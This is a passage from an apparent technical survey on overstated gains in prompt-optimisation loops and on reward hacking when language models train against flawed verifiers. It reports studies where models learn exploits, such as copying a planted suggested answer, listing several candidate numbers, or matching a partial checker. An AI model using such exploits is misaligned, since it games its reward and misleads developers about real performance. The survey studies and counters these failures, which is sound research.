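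An inflated score doesn't mean that the loop achieved nothing. The 7B model's TREC loops gained 14 real points with only 16 questions. The score is most misleading when little real progress is available. When the newer Qwen3.5-4B started from an instruction that was already good, loops with 16 questions reported gains of 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77. The real changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 questions, they reported 6.0 and 3.6 points and really gained 4.6 and 2.0. (Hu and Tang added half of these seeds after seeing the first results, so this comparison is exploratory.)

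### A lucky incumbent

Reusing the selection set may also limit the damage, because an incumbent that won partly by luck keeps its lucky score, and later versions have to beat it. Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 60% but it got 12 of the 16 questions right. A new version with a true accuracy of 65% must now get at least 13 right, and it has a 13% chance of doing so if its errors are independent of the incumbent's. Against an incumbent with a typical score of 9 or 10, it would need only 10 or 11.

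Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It makes the loop more cautious about harmful changes, but it can also keep out real improvements. Their data are consistent with this idea but don't prove it. With 16 questions, the measured gains from changes adopted against an already selected incumbent were 5.2 points too high, while the model for fresh questions gives 9.7. The total error still grew. The incumbent's excess score relative to the starting instruction averaged 7.6 points in rounds 1 to 3 and 13.6 points in rounds 11 to 20.

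It is unclear how many real improvements lock-in prevents. About 14% of late rewrites had held-out gains between 0 and 1.8 points, which are too small to distinguish from no gain with 600 questions.

Drawing new questions every round would remove the lucky score, but it didn't help in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. On TREC with 64 questions, loops with fresh questions adopted about twice as many changes (33 against 16 over three seeds), and a larger share of those changes were harmful. The loops with fresh questions gained 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 for loops that reused their questions. Three seeds are weak evidence. A plausible reason for the result is that when most proposals are harmful, each fresh draw gives another bad one a chance to score well.

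### Stricter acceptance rules

A loop could demand more evidence before it adopts a change. If the measurement errors are independent, the best rule for a single decision is to adopt the top version only if its measured gain exceeds

−μ · e² / s²

where μ is the average true effect of a rewrite. In pilot runs of the 1.5B model on TREC, later rewrites had μ = −9.4 points and s = 7.1 points. With an error of 9.7 points, the threshold is 17.5 points, or three questions out of 16. With 256 questions the error is a quarter as large and the threshold about 1.1 points.

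Hu and Tang tested a version of this rule that also allows for the shared error. On isolated decisions with 16 fresh questions, it beat greedy acceptance by 0.77 points per decision, mainly because it adopted a change 8% of the time instead of 44%. The advantage disappeared over whole runs, where loops using the calibrated rule with 16 questions ended an average of 2.1 points below greedy loops, with a standard error of 1.1.

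Select-then-confirm did no better. It picks the best version on half of the selection set and adopts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half. These loops ended 1.6 points below greedy ones (standard error 1.2). Neither difference is statistically significant, though the test of the calibrated rule would probably have detected an improvement of 3.2 points or more. With 16 questions, each half has only eight, so both the choice and the confirmation are very noisy.

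*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) reports better results for a strict rule based on betting. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and uses only questions that exactly one of the two prompts answers correctly. It multiplies the wealth by 1.5 if the new prompt is right and by 0.5 if the old one is, and adopts the new prompt when the wealth reaches 20. If the new prompt is no better, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. Eight wins in a row from the start are enough, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

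ZayxShawn's experiments used small Qwen2.5 models and judged one edit per round on 40 questions. When no large gain was available, greedy loops adopted 13 to 21 edits per run on GSM8K, while PACE adopted almost none. In a separate check, 72% to 100% of the edits adopted by the greedy loops showed no improvement. When the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, PACE adopted only the edit that removed it. Greedy loops usually found this edit too, but 30% to 42% of the edits they adopted were false improvements.

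The two sets of results are compatible. ZayxShawn's tests offered either one large gain or none, so there was little improvement for a strict rule to miss. On TREC, much of the progress in Hu and Tang's loops came from several smaller gains. With an ordinary significance test on 16 questions, the loops adopted only three changes in 16 TREC runs, and ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the 1.5B model and 12.3 points below with the 7B model. PACE's guarantee also covers only one fixed candidate on fresh questions. Picking the best of four before testing, or reusing the questions in later rounds, invalidates it.

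### Prompt optimisers and agent harnesses

The overstatement also appears in tools that developers use. GEPA rewrites prompts by reflecting on their failures, keeps a pool of candidates, and returns the one with the best validation score. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed set of instructions and searches among them. Hu and Tang ran both with Qwen3.5-4B as the task model:

| Optimiser and task | Validation questions | Reported gain | Held-out gain |
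|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With GEPA, more validation questions made the reported gain more accurate but did not increase the real gain. Every run had the same budget of 2,250 scored answers, so scoring each prompt on more questions left fewer prompts to choose from. Runs with 16 questions could build a pool of 91 prompts, compared with nine for runs with 256. MIPROv2 chose from nearly the same instructions with either number of questions, and the larger set doubled its real gain on TREC. These results give no reason to doubt GEPA's published gains, which were measured on separate test sets.

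The bias is smaller when a developer makes only one final choice on a separate set of questions. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open models on maths and law questions. The winning prompt's score exceeded their reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average. Not all of this gap is luck, because the reference is a weighted average over the shortlisted prompts, and the weights are nearly equal: a prompt with 40% accuracy gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 30%. The reference is therefore close to the accuracy of an average shortlisted prompt, which should be lower than the winner's.

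Another of the paper's estimates is a better comparison. It repeatedly picks a winner on part of the questions and scores it on the rest. The ordinary winner's score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this estimate. The paper's proposed method, SIREN, splits the questions in a similar way, but uses soft weights and adds confidence intervals. It makes the reported score more accurate but doesn't change which prompts the search finds.

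*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied loops that rewrite an agent's harness (its prompts, tools, memory and control code). The researchers evolved harnesses on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, chose the best on ten others, and tested it on 34 more. Average accuracy over three models was 63.2% both before and after evolution. When the loop could use the tests it was later graded on, the evolved harness solved 69.7% of tasks per attempt, compared with 67.6% for the original. Making five attempts with the original harness and using the tests to pick a successful one solved 82.0%.

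Harness evolution did much better on games. Letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness while playing raised its score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, from 43.3 to 77.5. The aim was to do well on each game, so adapting to that game counts as success. The result doesn't show that the revised harness would help with other games.

### From prompts to weights

GRPO scores new answers at every step, so it doesn't keep an earlier winner whose lucky score later candidates must beat. The 13-to-20-point figure is therefore weak evidence of how large any bias in iGRPO is.

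The same problem arises when a developer chooses among training runs or checkpoints by their validation scores. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, each with 50% accuracy, and the developer tests them on 100 questions. If their errors were independent, the best score would be about 7.7 points too high on average. The actual overestimate would be smaller because the checkpoints answer the same questions and share some errors.

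Training repeatedly on a fixed problem set can lead a model to memorise individual problems. These prompt loops hardly have this risk, because a short instruction can store far less than a network with billions of weights. Any wrong reference answer also recurs in every pass. Memorisation can show up as a growing gap between training and held-out reward, like the one Tan reports. iGRPO's main runs made only one pass through their problems, so the model had little opportunity to memorise answers.

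In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how repeated self-training changes a model's weights. In each of three rounds, they had Qwen3-8B answer 256 maths problems and fine-tuned it on the answers that were correct or that matched the majority. To see how much of the apparent change was noise, they also tested an untrained copy twice. With one answer per problem, the copy seemed to lose the ability to solve nine of 200 problems and gain the ability to solve six. With 128 answers per problem, it seemed to lose one and gain none.

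Even with this more careful measurement, the trained models had lost abilities. On 1,163 problems of borderline difficulty, selecting correct answers raised average accuracy by 5.6 points, but 106 problems that the model had solved at least half the time no longer counted as solved. The number was 88 with majority voting and typically eight for an untrained model in a matching test. The problems were chosen to make losses easy to see, so the rate of loss would be lower on an ordinary test.

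Self-training also did little for the hardest problems. Of 22 AIME problems that the original model almost never solved, self-training improved zero to two, while fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers improved eight to eleven. This fits the idea that selecting among a model's own answers mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. However, the experiment ran for only three short rounds on one model, so longer training might not have the same limit.

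Xu and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning with a majority-vote reward, and training collapsed on all three seeds on AIME. In one run, the votes showed no sign of the collapse. The majority answers became more accurate (77.9% to 85.1%) and agreement increased, while the share of evaluation answers cut off at the length limit rose from 47% to 96%.

### Retraining on outputs that one reward selected

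Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if selection and retraining continue indefinitely. In each round, the model writes K outputs, and the selection step picks one with probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. The next model learns the distribution of the selected outputs. With many candidates, the probability of an output x changes to

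p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^{r(x)} / E[e^r]

After t rounds, the model's distribution p_t is proportional to p₀ · e^{t·r}, where p₀ is the original model's distribution and r is the reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β ends at a distribution proportional to p₀ · e^{r/β}, so t rounds of retraining have the same effect as a penalty of strength 1/t. Each round weakens the effective penalty for moving away from the original model, although no single round looks extreme.

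Suppose 10% of a model's outputs have a reward of 1, 45% have 0.5 and 45% have 0. The formula gives:

| Rounds | Reward 1 | Reward 0.5 | Reward 0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 45% | 45% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.67 |
| 6 | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 97% | 3% | <1% | 0.99 |

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises to its maximum and its variance falls to zero. A smaller K slows this down, because an output's probability can grow at most K-fold in a round. The proof assumes a bounded reward and a model that learns each distribution perfectly.

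This loss of diversity is harmless if every top-scoring output is good. Selection with a two-valued reward leaves the ratio of exploits to honest solutions unchanged, but with a graded reward, even a small scoring advantage for exploits compounds. If exploits score 1.1 and honest solutions score 1.0, the ratio grows by a factor of e^0.1 per round. If there were 1 exploit per 100 honest solutions at the start, exploits would be in the majority after 50 rounds.

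Real models also lose diversity because each round's training set is finite. An output with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples, and the next model may then never produce it. Researchers call this decline over many rounds "model collapse." It can happen without any reward, and selection speeds it up by also removing low-scoring outputs.

### Real data and verified data

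Adding data from the original distribution in every round limits the drift. If half of each training set is original data, every output keeps at least half of its original probability. In the example above, outputs with the top reward would level off at about 25% instead of approaching 100%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r is still higher than in the original data, so mixing gives up some reward in exchange for diversity. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends capping the share of synthetic data, adding human data in every round, and tracking whether rare outputs survive.

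However, original data doesn't correct the reward. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested this on image models while an attacker manipulated the selection. Mixing in real images moved the outputs back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount was not enough to defend against the attack. The preferences behind the selection can also change over time. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026), users' preferences shift in response to the model's outputs, so the preferences and the model can drift together. Reference data again has a stabilising effect.

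Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) show in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that two rewards can preserve diversity without any real data. Their loop uses one reward with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q. If the rewards favour clearly different outputs, and outputs that neither favours keep losing probability, the model ends up producing the two favoured kinds of output in proportions close to q and 1 − q.

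Diversity alone does not protect against exploits, because the mixture could consist of one exploit for each reward. But if honest solutions score highly on both rewards and each exploit scores highly on only one, honest solutions gain relative to either exploit in every round. This follows from the update rule, but Falahati and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that no output is near the top for both rewards.

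Another approach is to verify the new data and stop each model from inheriting the last one's weights. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) selects new questions in each round, has a strong labeller answer them, and fine-tunes the same base model on all the data collected so far. Restarting from the base model discards any flaws in the previous weights, but a wrong answer that passes verification stays in the training data for every later model.

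## Checking with something the loop has not used

No amount of data from one verifier can reveal which of its accepted answers are wrong. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses an answer checker as the reward. They compare two cases with the same verifier, one where every accepted answer is correct and one where some are wrong. Training uses only the verdicts, so the answers, rewards and gradients have the same distribution in both cases, and any test based on them would report errors equally often in each. Finding wrongly accepted answers therefore requires information from outside the loop, and a second source helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the verifier's.

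### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

An early version of this idea comes from Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method in which an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s. After receiving a reward r and arriving in state s′, the agent moves its estimate towards

r + γ · maxₐ Q(s′, a)

where γ discounts later rewards. The same estimate picks the best next action and supplies its value, so a lucky overestimate gets picked and then passed back to earlier states.

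*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) showed how large this overestimate can be in roulette. The player can either stop playing, which earns nothing, or make one of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning valued every bet at about $22.65 with one learning-rate schedule and about $9.61 with another.

Double Q-learning keeps two estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, which learn from different experiences. Each update goes as follows:

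1. Pick one of the two estimates at random, say Q₁.
2. Find the action a* that Q₁ rates highest in the next state.
3. Move Q₁ towards r + γ · Q₂(s′, a*).

Q₁ can still overrate a bad action and select it. But Q₂ learned from different experiences, so it isn't especially likely to overrate the same action. The method can instead underestimate the value of the best action, because Q₁ sometimes picks a worse one. In the roulette test this underestimation was insignificant, and the values converged much faster.

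The argument fails for errors that both estimates share. Suppose two verifiers score a draft as

first score = true value + shared error + first verifier's own error

second score = true value + shared error + second verifier's own error

If the first verifier picks the winner, the second verifier's own error averages zero for that draft. The shared error doesn't, because it helped the draft win. In the earlier example with 16 drafts, where value and error had equal variance, the winner scored 2.50 and was worth 1.25. A second score for the same winner would average:

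| Share of the error variance common to both | Second score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Half | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| All | 2.50 | 1.25 |

*Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) applies the same split to a judge whose scores vary from call to call. With K scores per answer, the method picks the winner by the average of K − 1 scores and estimates its value from the remaining one. It repeats this with each score held out in turn and averages the results. The estimate is unbiased if the scores are independent. In a simulation with true values between 0 and 1, it was 0.04 too high when repeated scores of an answer had a correlation of 0.1, and 0.24 too high at a correlation of 0.8.

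Holding out scores also makes the estimate noisier, and in many of the simulated cases the simple biased estimate had the smaller total error. Shah and Li prove that no method can give an unbiased estimate for a selector that uses all K scores if those are the only data. One fresh score for the winner is enough for an unbiased estimate, so a developer who scores four drafts once each needs only one more scoring call.

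A second estimate derived from the first will share many of its errors. Double DQN, a neural-network version of double Q-learning, takes its second estimate from an older copy of the same network, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that this removes only part of the bias. The slow teacher in Co-rewarding has the same weakness. Training on separate data doesn't guarantee different errors either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that spurious gains can appear even when the model used to choose and the model used to evaluate learn from different halves of the data, unless both are correctly specified and unregularised.

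### A second verifier in iGRPO

iGRPO ignores a draft's score after selection, so it has no inflated value to correct. A developer could instead split the verifier's two jobs. One verifier would score the drafts and another the refinements:

selected draft = the draft with the highest R_select

Aⱼ = (R_train(oⱼ) − group mean) / group standard deviation

The rest of the algorithm would stay the same, including the number of scoring calls.

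The earlier example considered a flawed verifier paired with a perfect one. More realistically, both have flaws. Suppose each accepts the honest successes, which are 2% of drafts, plus exploits that make up another 1%. As before, the model copies an honest solution half the time and an exploit 90% of the time. What matters is how many exploits work on both verifiers:

| Exploits that work on both | Honest refinements | Rewarded exploits | Ratio | Ratio if failed drafts stay out of the prompt |
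|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.7% | 4.4% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Half | 5.7% | 3.1% | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| None | 5.7% | 1.7% | 3.3 | 6.1 |

Without drafts, the ratio was 2.0, so with these numbers a second verifier that shares half of the first one's exploits only brings the ratio back to that of plain GRPO. The last column is higher because a draft that the selector rejects can still enter the prompt when all four drafts fail, and that draft may contain an exploit that works on the other verifier.

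No published experiment appears to have trained iGRPO, or anything close to it, with one verifier for selecting drafts and a separate one for training. The figures in the table are therefore only calculated from assumed copying rates.

The main difficulty is building a second verifier that is good enough to use. If it is worse than the first, the developer must decide whether to use it for training or selection. Random errors hurt selection more and exploitable flaws hurt training more, so a noisy verifier without known exploits would probably work better for training, and an accurate one with a known exploit for selection. Some pairs are useless because both verifiers make the same errors. For example, two answer-matching programs that use the same answer key will both accept a wrong answer if the key contains it.

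### Finding verifiers with different flaws

Judges from different companies are less independent than they look. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer to each question was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

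Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 independent votes. The last four judges add only 0.22 of a vote, and no number of similar judges could exceed about 2.6. On a second set of questions, the best single judge was right 84.2% of the time and the panel's majority 77.7%.

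For iGRPO the relevant case is k = 2, where the second judge adds 0.44 of an effective vote at the average correlation. But correlations between pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, which gives 1.72 effective votes for the best pair and 1.25 for the worst, so it is worth measuring the correlation on a few hundred labelled answers before choosing a pair. Errors may be less correlated on maths, because people often disagree about Kohli's questions, though a test on pairs of chatbot answers also gave about two effective votes.

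A developer can also look for flaws before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. It also recommends running a strict and a permissive version of the verifier on the same answers and inspecting those where they differ. The comparison takes little effort, but it can't reveal a flaw that both versions have.

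Contradictions can expose some shared flaws without labels. A model that accepts both a claim and its negation must be wrong about one of them. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses this to compute a lower bound on the error that several models share. The true figure may be much higher, because consistent errors produce no contradictions.

### Ensembles of reward models

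An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. They compared ensembles of five reward models built from different pretrained models with ensembles of five built from the same one.

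Eisenstein and colleagues combined the members' scores by taking the mean, the median, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the score when the members disagree. Because training on pairs fixes only the differences between scores, each member could have its own zero point, which would make a median meaningless. They therefore added a term to the training objective that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair near zero.

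The individual reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data, but when one was used to pick the best of several answers, the others scored that answer lower. The drop was larger for models with different pretraining, and two such models chose different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time. A developer who wants a second reward model for iGRPO therefore has reason to avoid one fine-tuned from the same base as the first.

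Ensembles of reward models worked better than single reward models in both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, and ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did best. They still didn't stop reward hacking. Models trained to summarise accurately wrote summaries that were too short, models trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused stock formats. All the members of the ensemble gave these features high scores.

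*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models in an ensemble are right on average, the true reward lost to their errors shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models. It also proves that if the models share a bias, training converges on the policy that is best according to their biased average.

In the example with 16 drafts, adding more scorers soon brings little further benefit. If the scorers share half their error variance, averaging five of them raises the winner's true value from 1.25 to 1.40. Averaging infinitely many would raise it only to 1.44, while a perfect scorer would raise it to 1.77.

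A more recent experiment showed the same limit in training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), models evaluate another model's solutions. Several evaluators gave a smoother reward than one, but late in training the reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K fell, as also happened with a single evaluator.

Errors can also cluster by question. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) finds signs that one verifier's mistakes tend to occur together within a group of answers to the same question, and argues that a larger panel of verifiers wouldn't change this. The study couldn't separate this clustering from differences in how hard the questions are. A panel should still help if its members fail on different questions.

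An ensemble of five requires five scoring calls per answer, and varying the members' pretraining takes far more compute. Using the whole ensemble in iGRPO both to select drafts and to score refinements is still reuse, so an exploit that inflates the average score is rewarded twice. A developer could let two members select drafts and three score refinements. That would remove some exploits but make the scores noisier for both jobs, and nobody seems to have tested whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

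### Buying true labels for a sample

Thoroughly checking a small random sample of answers, by hand or with a resource-intensive test, can correct a reward that is easy to compute but flawed, if the developer combines the checks with the reward correctly. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, November 2026) assigns a value to two kinds of evidence. Audits reveal hidden facts during a task, while verification reveals the outcome afterwards. The paper's arithmetic experiment with a language model uses only verification.

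Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, had to work out integer expressions. Each prompt contained a classmate's suggested answer, which was right 30% of the time. Half of the proxy reward came from a predictor of correctness and half from agreeing with the classmate, so copying the suggestion was a known exploit.

Let Y be the true outcome, P the proxy reward, and ρ the chance that a response gets checked. V is 1 for a checked response and 0 for any other. The corrected reward is

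R = P + V · (Y − P) / ρ

Dividing by ρ scales up the correction from each check to account for the responses that nobody checked, so R averages exactly Y. Suppose 5% of responses are checked, and a wrong answer that copies the suggestion has a proxy reward of 0.6 and a Y of 0. Its reward is 0.6 if unchecked and 0.6 − 0.6/0.05 = −11.4 if checked, which averages 0.

The obvious alternative is to use the true outcome where it is known and the proxy everywhere else. The same wrong answer then averages 0.57. A right answer that ignores the suggestion and has a proxy reward of 0.4 averages only 0.43, so training would still favour copying. The results, averaged over three seeds, bear this out:

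| Reward | Responses checked | Final accuracy | Answers matching the suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 0% | 31.8% | 99.7% |
| Proxy with ten times the KL penalty | 0% | 79.8% | 42.2% |
| Uncorrected mixture | 5% | 32.0% | 99.3% |
| Uncorrected mixture | 20% | 44.8% | 85.3% |
| Checked responses only, reweighted | 5% | 97.5% | 31.7% |
| Corrected proxy | 5% | 96.5% | 32.2% |
| Corrected proxy, recalibrated during training | 5% | 98.1% | 31.4% |
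| True outcome | 100% | 98.2% | 31.5% |

At a 5% checking rate, the recalibrated version used about 1,290 checks on 25,600 responses. It also needed 4,096 labelled responses beforehand to build the predictor, which brought the total to about 5,400. Training on the checked responses alone didn't need those extra labels and reached nearly the same final accuracy, though it learned more slowly. It may be the better choice for a short run on an easy task.

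Checking few responses adds noise. The correction adds a variance of (1/ρ − 1)·(Y − P)², where ρ is the rate of checking, Y is the true value and P is the proxy's estimate. The first factor is 4 at a rate of 20% and 19 at 5%. A proxy that is usually close to the truth still helps because it keeps the second factor small.

Moya and colleagues use true labels differently. Their model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying it always passed. Their method works in three steps:

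1. Check some of the accepted answers, and find the update that would make the wrong ones less likely.
2. Remove the part of that update that would change how fast the acceptance rate rises.
3. Add the rest to the ordinary reward update.

In this setting, the verifier never rejects a correct answer, so every accepted answer is either correct or an exploit. If the acceptance rate stays on the same trajectory while exploits become less likely, correct answers must become more likely. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The share of correct answers was 95.2% when a quarter of accepted answers were checked and 97.2% when all of them were. The proof requires the checks to cover every exploit the model produces, so it doesn't guarantee the result from checking only a quarter.

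Both experiments planted one simple exploit in a model with half a billion parameters, and every check was exact. Human checkers make mistakes, and a rare exploit could go unnoticed for a long time. If 1 in 100 accepted answers is an exploit, about 300 checks are needed for a 95% chance of catching one.

In iGRPO, the checks would be most useful on the refinements. Checking 5% of selected drafts would still let 95% of exploits into the prompt, whereas the corrected reward removes the incentive to copy them. But GRPO's formula would need to change, because a reward of −11.4 in a group of four inflates the standard deviation and shrinks the other three advantages, so the correction would no longer be exact. Wang used a method that compares each answer's reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

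### Criteria written before the answer

A judge that reads an answer before deciding what a good answer needs may adjust its standards to fit that answer. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, calls this "principle drift". The model being trained learns to exploit the drift with showy or evasive answers. To prevent this, the judge writes its criteria from the question alone and then scores every answer against them. The paper reports more stable training, less reward hacking, and better answers in creative writing, safety and reasoning.

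Drift matters for reward reuse because a judge could reward the same trick twice, changing its criteria to suit a draft and again to suit a refinement that copies it. Fixed criteria prevent this and require only one extra call per question. They don't help if the criteria themselves are bad, as the lopsided medical rubrics were.

Criteria written in advance can also fail to separate the answers. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) tests rubrics made of hard rules, which an answer either meets or doesn't, and softer principles that a judge scores out of 100. The two answers tied on the hard rules in 41–42% of pairs, and in those pairs the better answer scored higher on the principles only 58–59% of the time. GRPO would still turn such near-random differences into advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small gaps.

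### Measuring with a different instrument

Many open training pipelines use one function to extract the answer, compute the reward and report accuracy. If that function accepts any response that contains the right number, a model can learn to mention several candidate numbers, which raises both its reward and its reported accuracy. Running a stricter extractor on saved responses would expose this and takes almost no compute. But a person or a strong judge model would have to read the solutions to find bad reasoning that ends in the right number.

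Mahmoud and colleagues used their panel of outside models to check the results of their rubric experiments and to compare judges before training. On 2,000 answers from the untrained model, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority 76–82% of the time and the stronger one 92%. This kind of comparison requires no training run, and here the weak judge was the one that later caused trouble.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, proposes a similar routine of scoring the trained policy with its training verifier and then with a panel that was not used in training. A policy that has only learned to satisfy its own verifier passes the first test and fails the second.

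The measure used for checking should also have different flaws from the reward used in the loop. Eisenstein and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of the preference data, then used one to train the policy and the other to evaluate it. The two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Both reward models came from base models with the same pretraining data, so the gap between their scores probably understated the reward hacking.

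Measurement needs far fewer labels than training. With 400 labelled answers and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 2 points, which is small enough to detect a reward that has drifted 10 points from the truth. A developer who also uses the labels to choose between checkpoints or verifiers needs fresh ones for the final estimate. When labels are scarce, setting some aside can do more harm than good, as it seemed to in select-then-confirm with only 16 questions.

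## Limiting the pressure on a shared reward

A developer with only one reward can still limit how strongly selection and training optimize for it. Researchers have tested most methods for doing this in selection alone or in training alone, so how well they would work in iGRPO is partly guesswork.

### Weaker selection

The simplest safeguard is to draw fewer drafts. In the earlier invented example, 2% of drafts were honest successes and 1% were exploits, and the model copied honest drafts half the time and exploits 90% of the time. Changing only the number of drafts gives:

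| Drafts | Honest refinements | Exploit refinements | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.9% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 5.7% | 4.4% | 1.3 |
| 16 | 14.4% | 12.3% | 1.2 |

Using fewer drafts reduces exploits and improves the ratio, but it also reduces the honest successes needed for training on a hard question. Even a single unselected draft gives a worse ratio than the 2.0 of plain GRPO, because the model copies exploits more readily than honest solutions. Using fewer drafts also reduces the advantage of blind copying. On the earlier question that the model solves 30% of the time, going from four drafts to two cuts this advantage from 0.46 to 0.21.

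Soft best-of-N, the softer rule that Khalaf and colleagues tested, selects draft i with probability

e^(β·Rᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(β·Rⱼ)

so β = 0 is a random choice and a very large β is ordinary best-of-N. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), which introduced the method, shows that with many samples the result approaches the distribution that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty aims for.

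With a two-valued reward, soft best-of-N has little advantage over ordinary best-of-N with a smaller N. On the hard question above, soft best-of-four with β = 1 selects an accepted draft 5.6% of the time, while ordinary best-of-two does so 5.9% of the time with half the samples. Under both methods, two-thirds of the accepted drafts selected are honest, because the scores don't distinguish honest drafts from exploits.

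Soft selection matters more when exploits score slightly higher than honest solutions. Suppose a judge gives 1.0 to exploits (5% of drafts), 0.9 to honest solutions (30%) and 0 to the rest. With four drafts, ordinary best-of-n selects an exploit 19% of the time, soft selection with β = 10 does so 15% of the time, and a random choice among all drafts above 0.8 does so 12% of the time. With 16 drafts, ordinary selection picks an exploit 56% of the time and the random choice 14%. However, the random choice also ignores real differences in quality above the threshold. iGRPO with a two-valued reward already works much like the random choice, because all accepted drafts tie.

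The right amount of softness depends on the reward's errors. Khalaf and colleagues find it by checking whether higher-scoring answers are still truly better among those the rule currently selects. If they are, sharper selection helps, and the best β is where the correlation between score and true quality among the selected answers reaches zero. In training, a developer would probably have to repeat this check with new true rewards as the policy changed. Khalaf and colleagues' alternative, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of samples for each prompt and keeps the best. It has one setting to tune instead of two.

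In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested soft selection on a robot-control model. A simulator with deliberate errors scored 75 candidate actions at each decision. When the simulated arm responded too weakly, ordinary selection completed 48.7% of tasks safely and soft selection completed 53.0%. When it responded too strongly, the figures were 47.8% and 52.2%. With noisy object positions, soft selection improved the rate by only 1.3 percentage points. Each result uses a different β. Very soft selection lost most of the gain over taking a single action without selection, which succeeded 43.8% of the time.

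Avoiding simulator errors can't fully explain these gains, because ordinary selection with an error-free simulator reached only 49.8%. That verifier still covered only five control steps, so softness may also have compensated for its short horizon. When Khattar and colleagues used the same scores to exclude every action that the noisy verifier predicted to be unsafe, the number of unsafe actions selected still rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75.

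*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites an experiment in which best-of-N got worse beyond 16 samples, using a reward model trained on preferences with 25% of the labels wrong. The paper also describes a variant that subtracts a penalty for straying from the original model's answers. None of this work trains a model on what it selects. The nearest training evidence on weak selection is the ThinkTwice experiment, where refining randomly chosen drafts still beat GRPO.

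### Limits on the update

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured what a KL penalty gains and costs on GSM8K. They trained Qwen2.5 models with either a rule-based reward or a small language-model judge that could see the correct answer. The table gives true accuracy on the test set:

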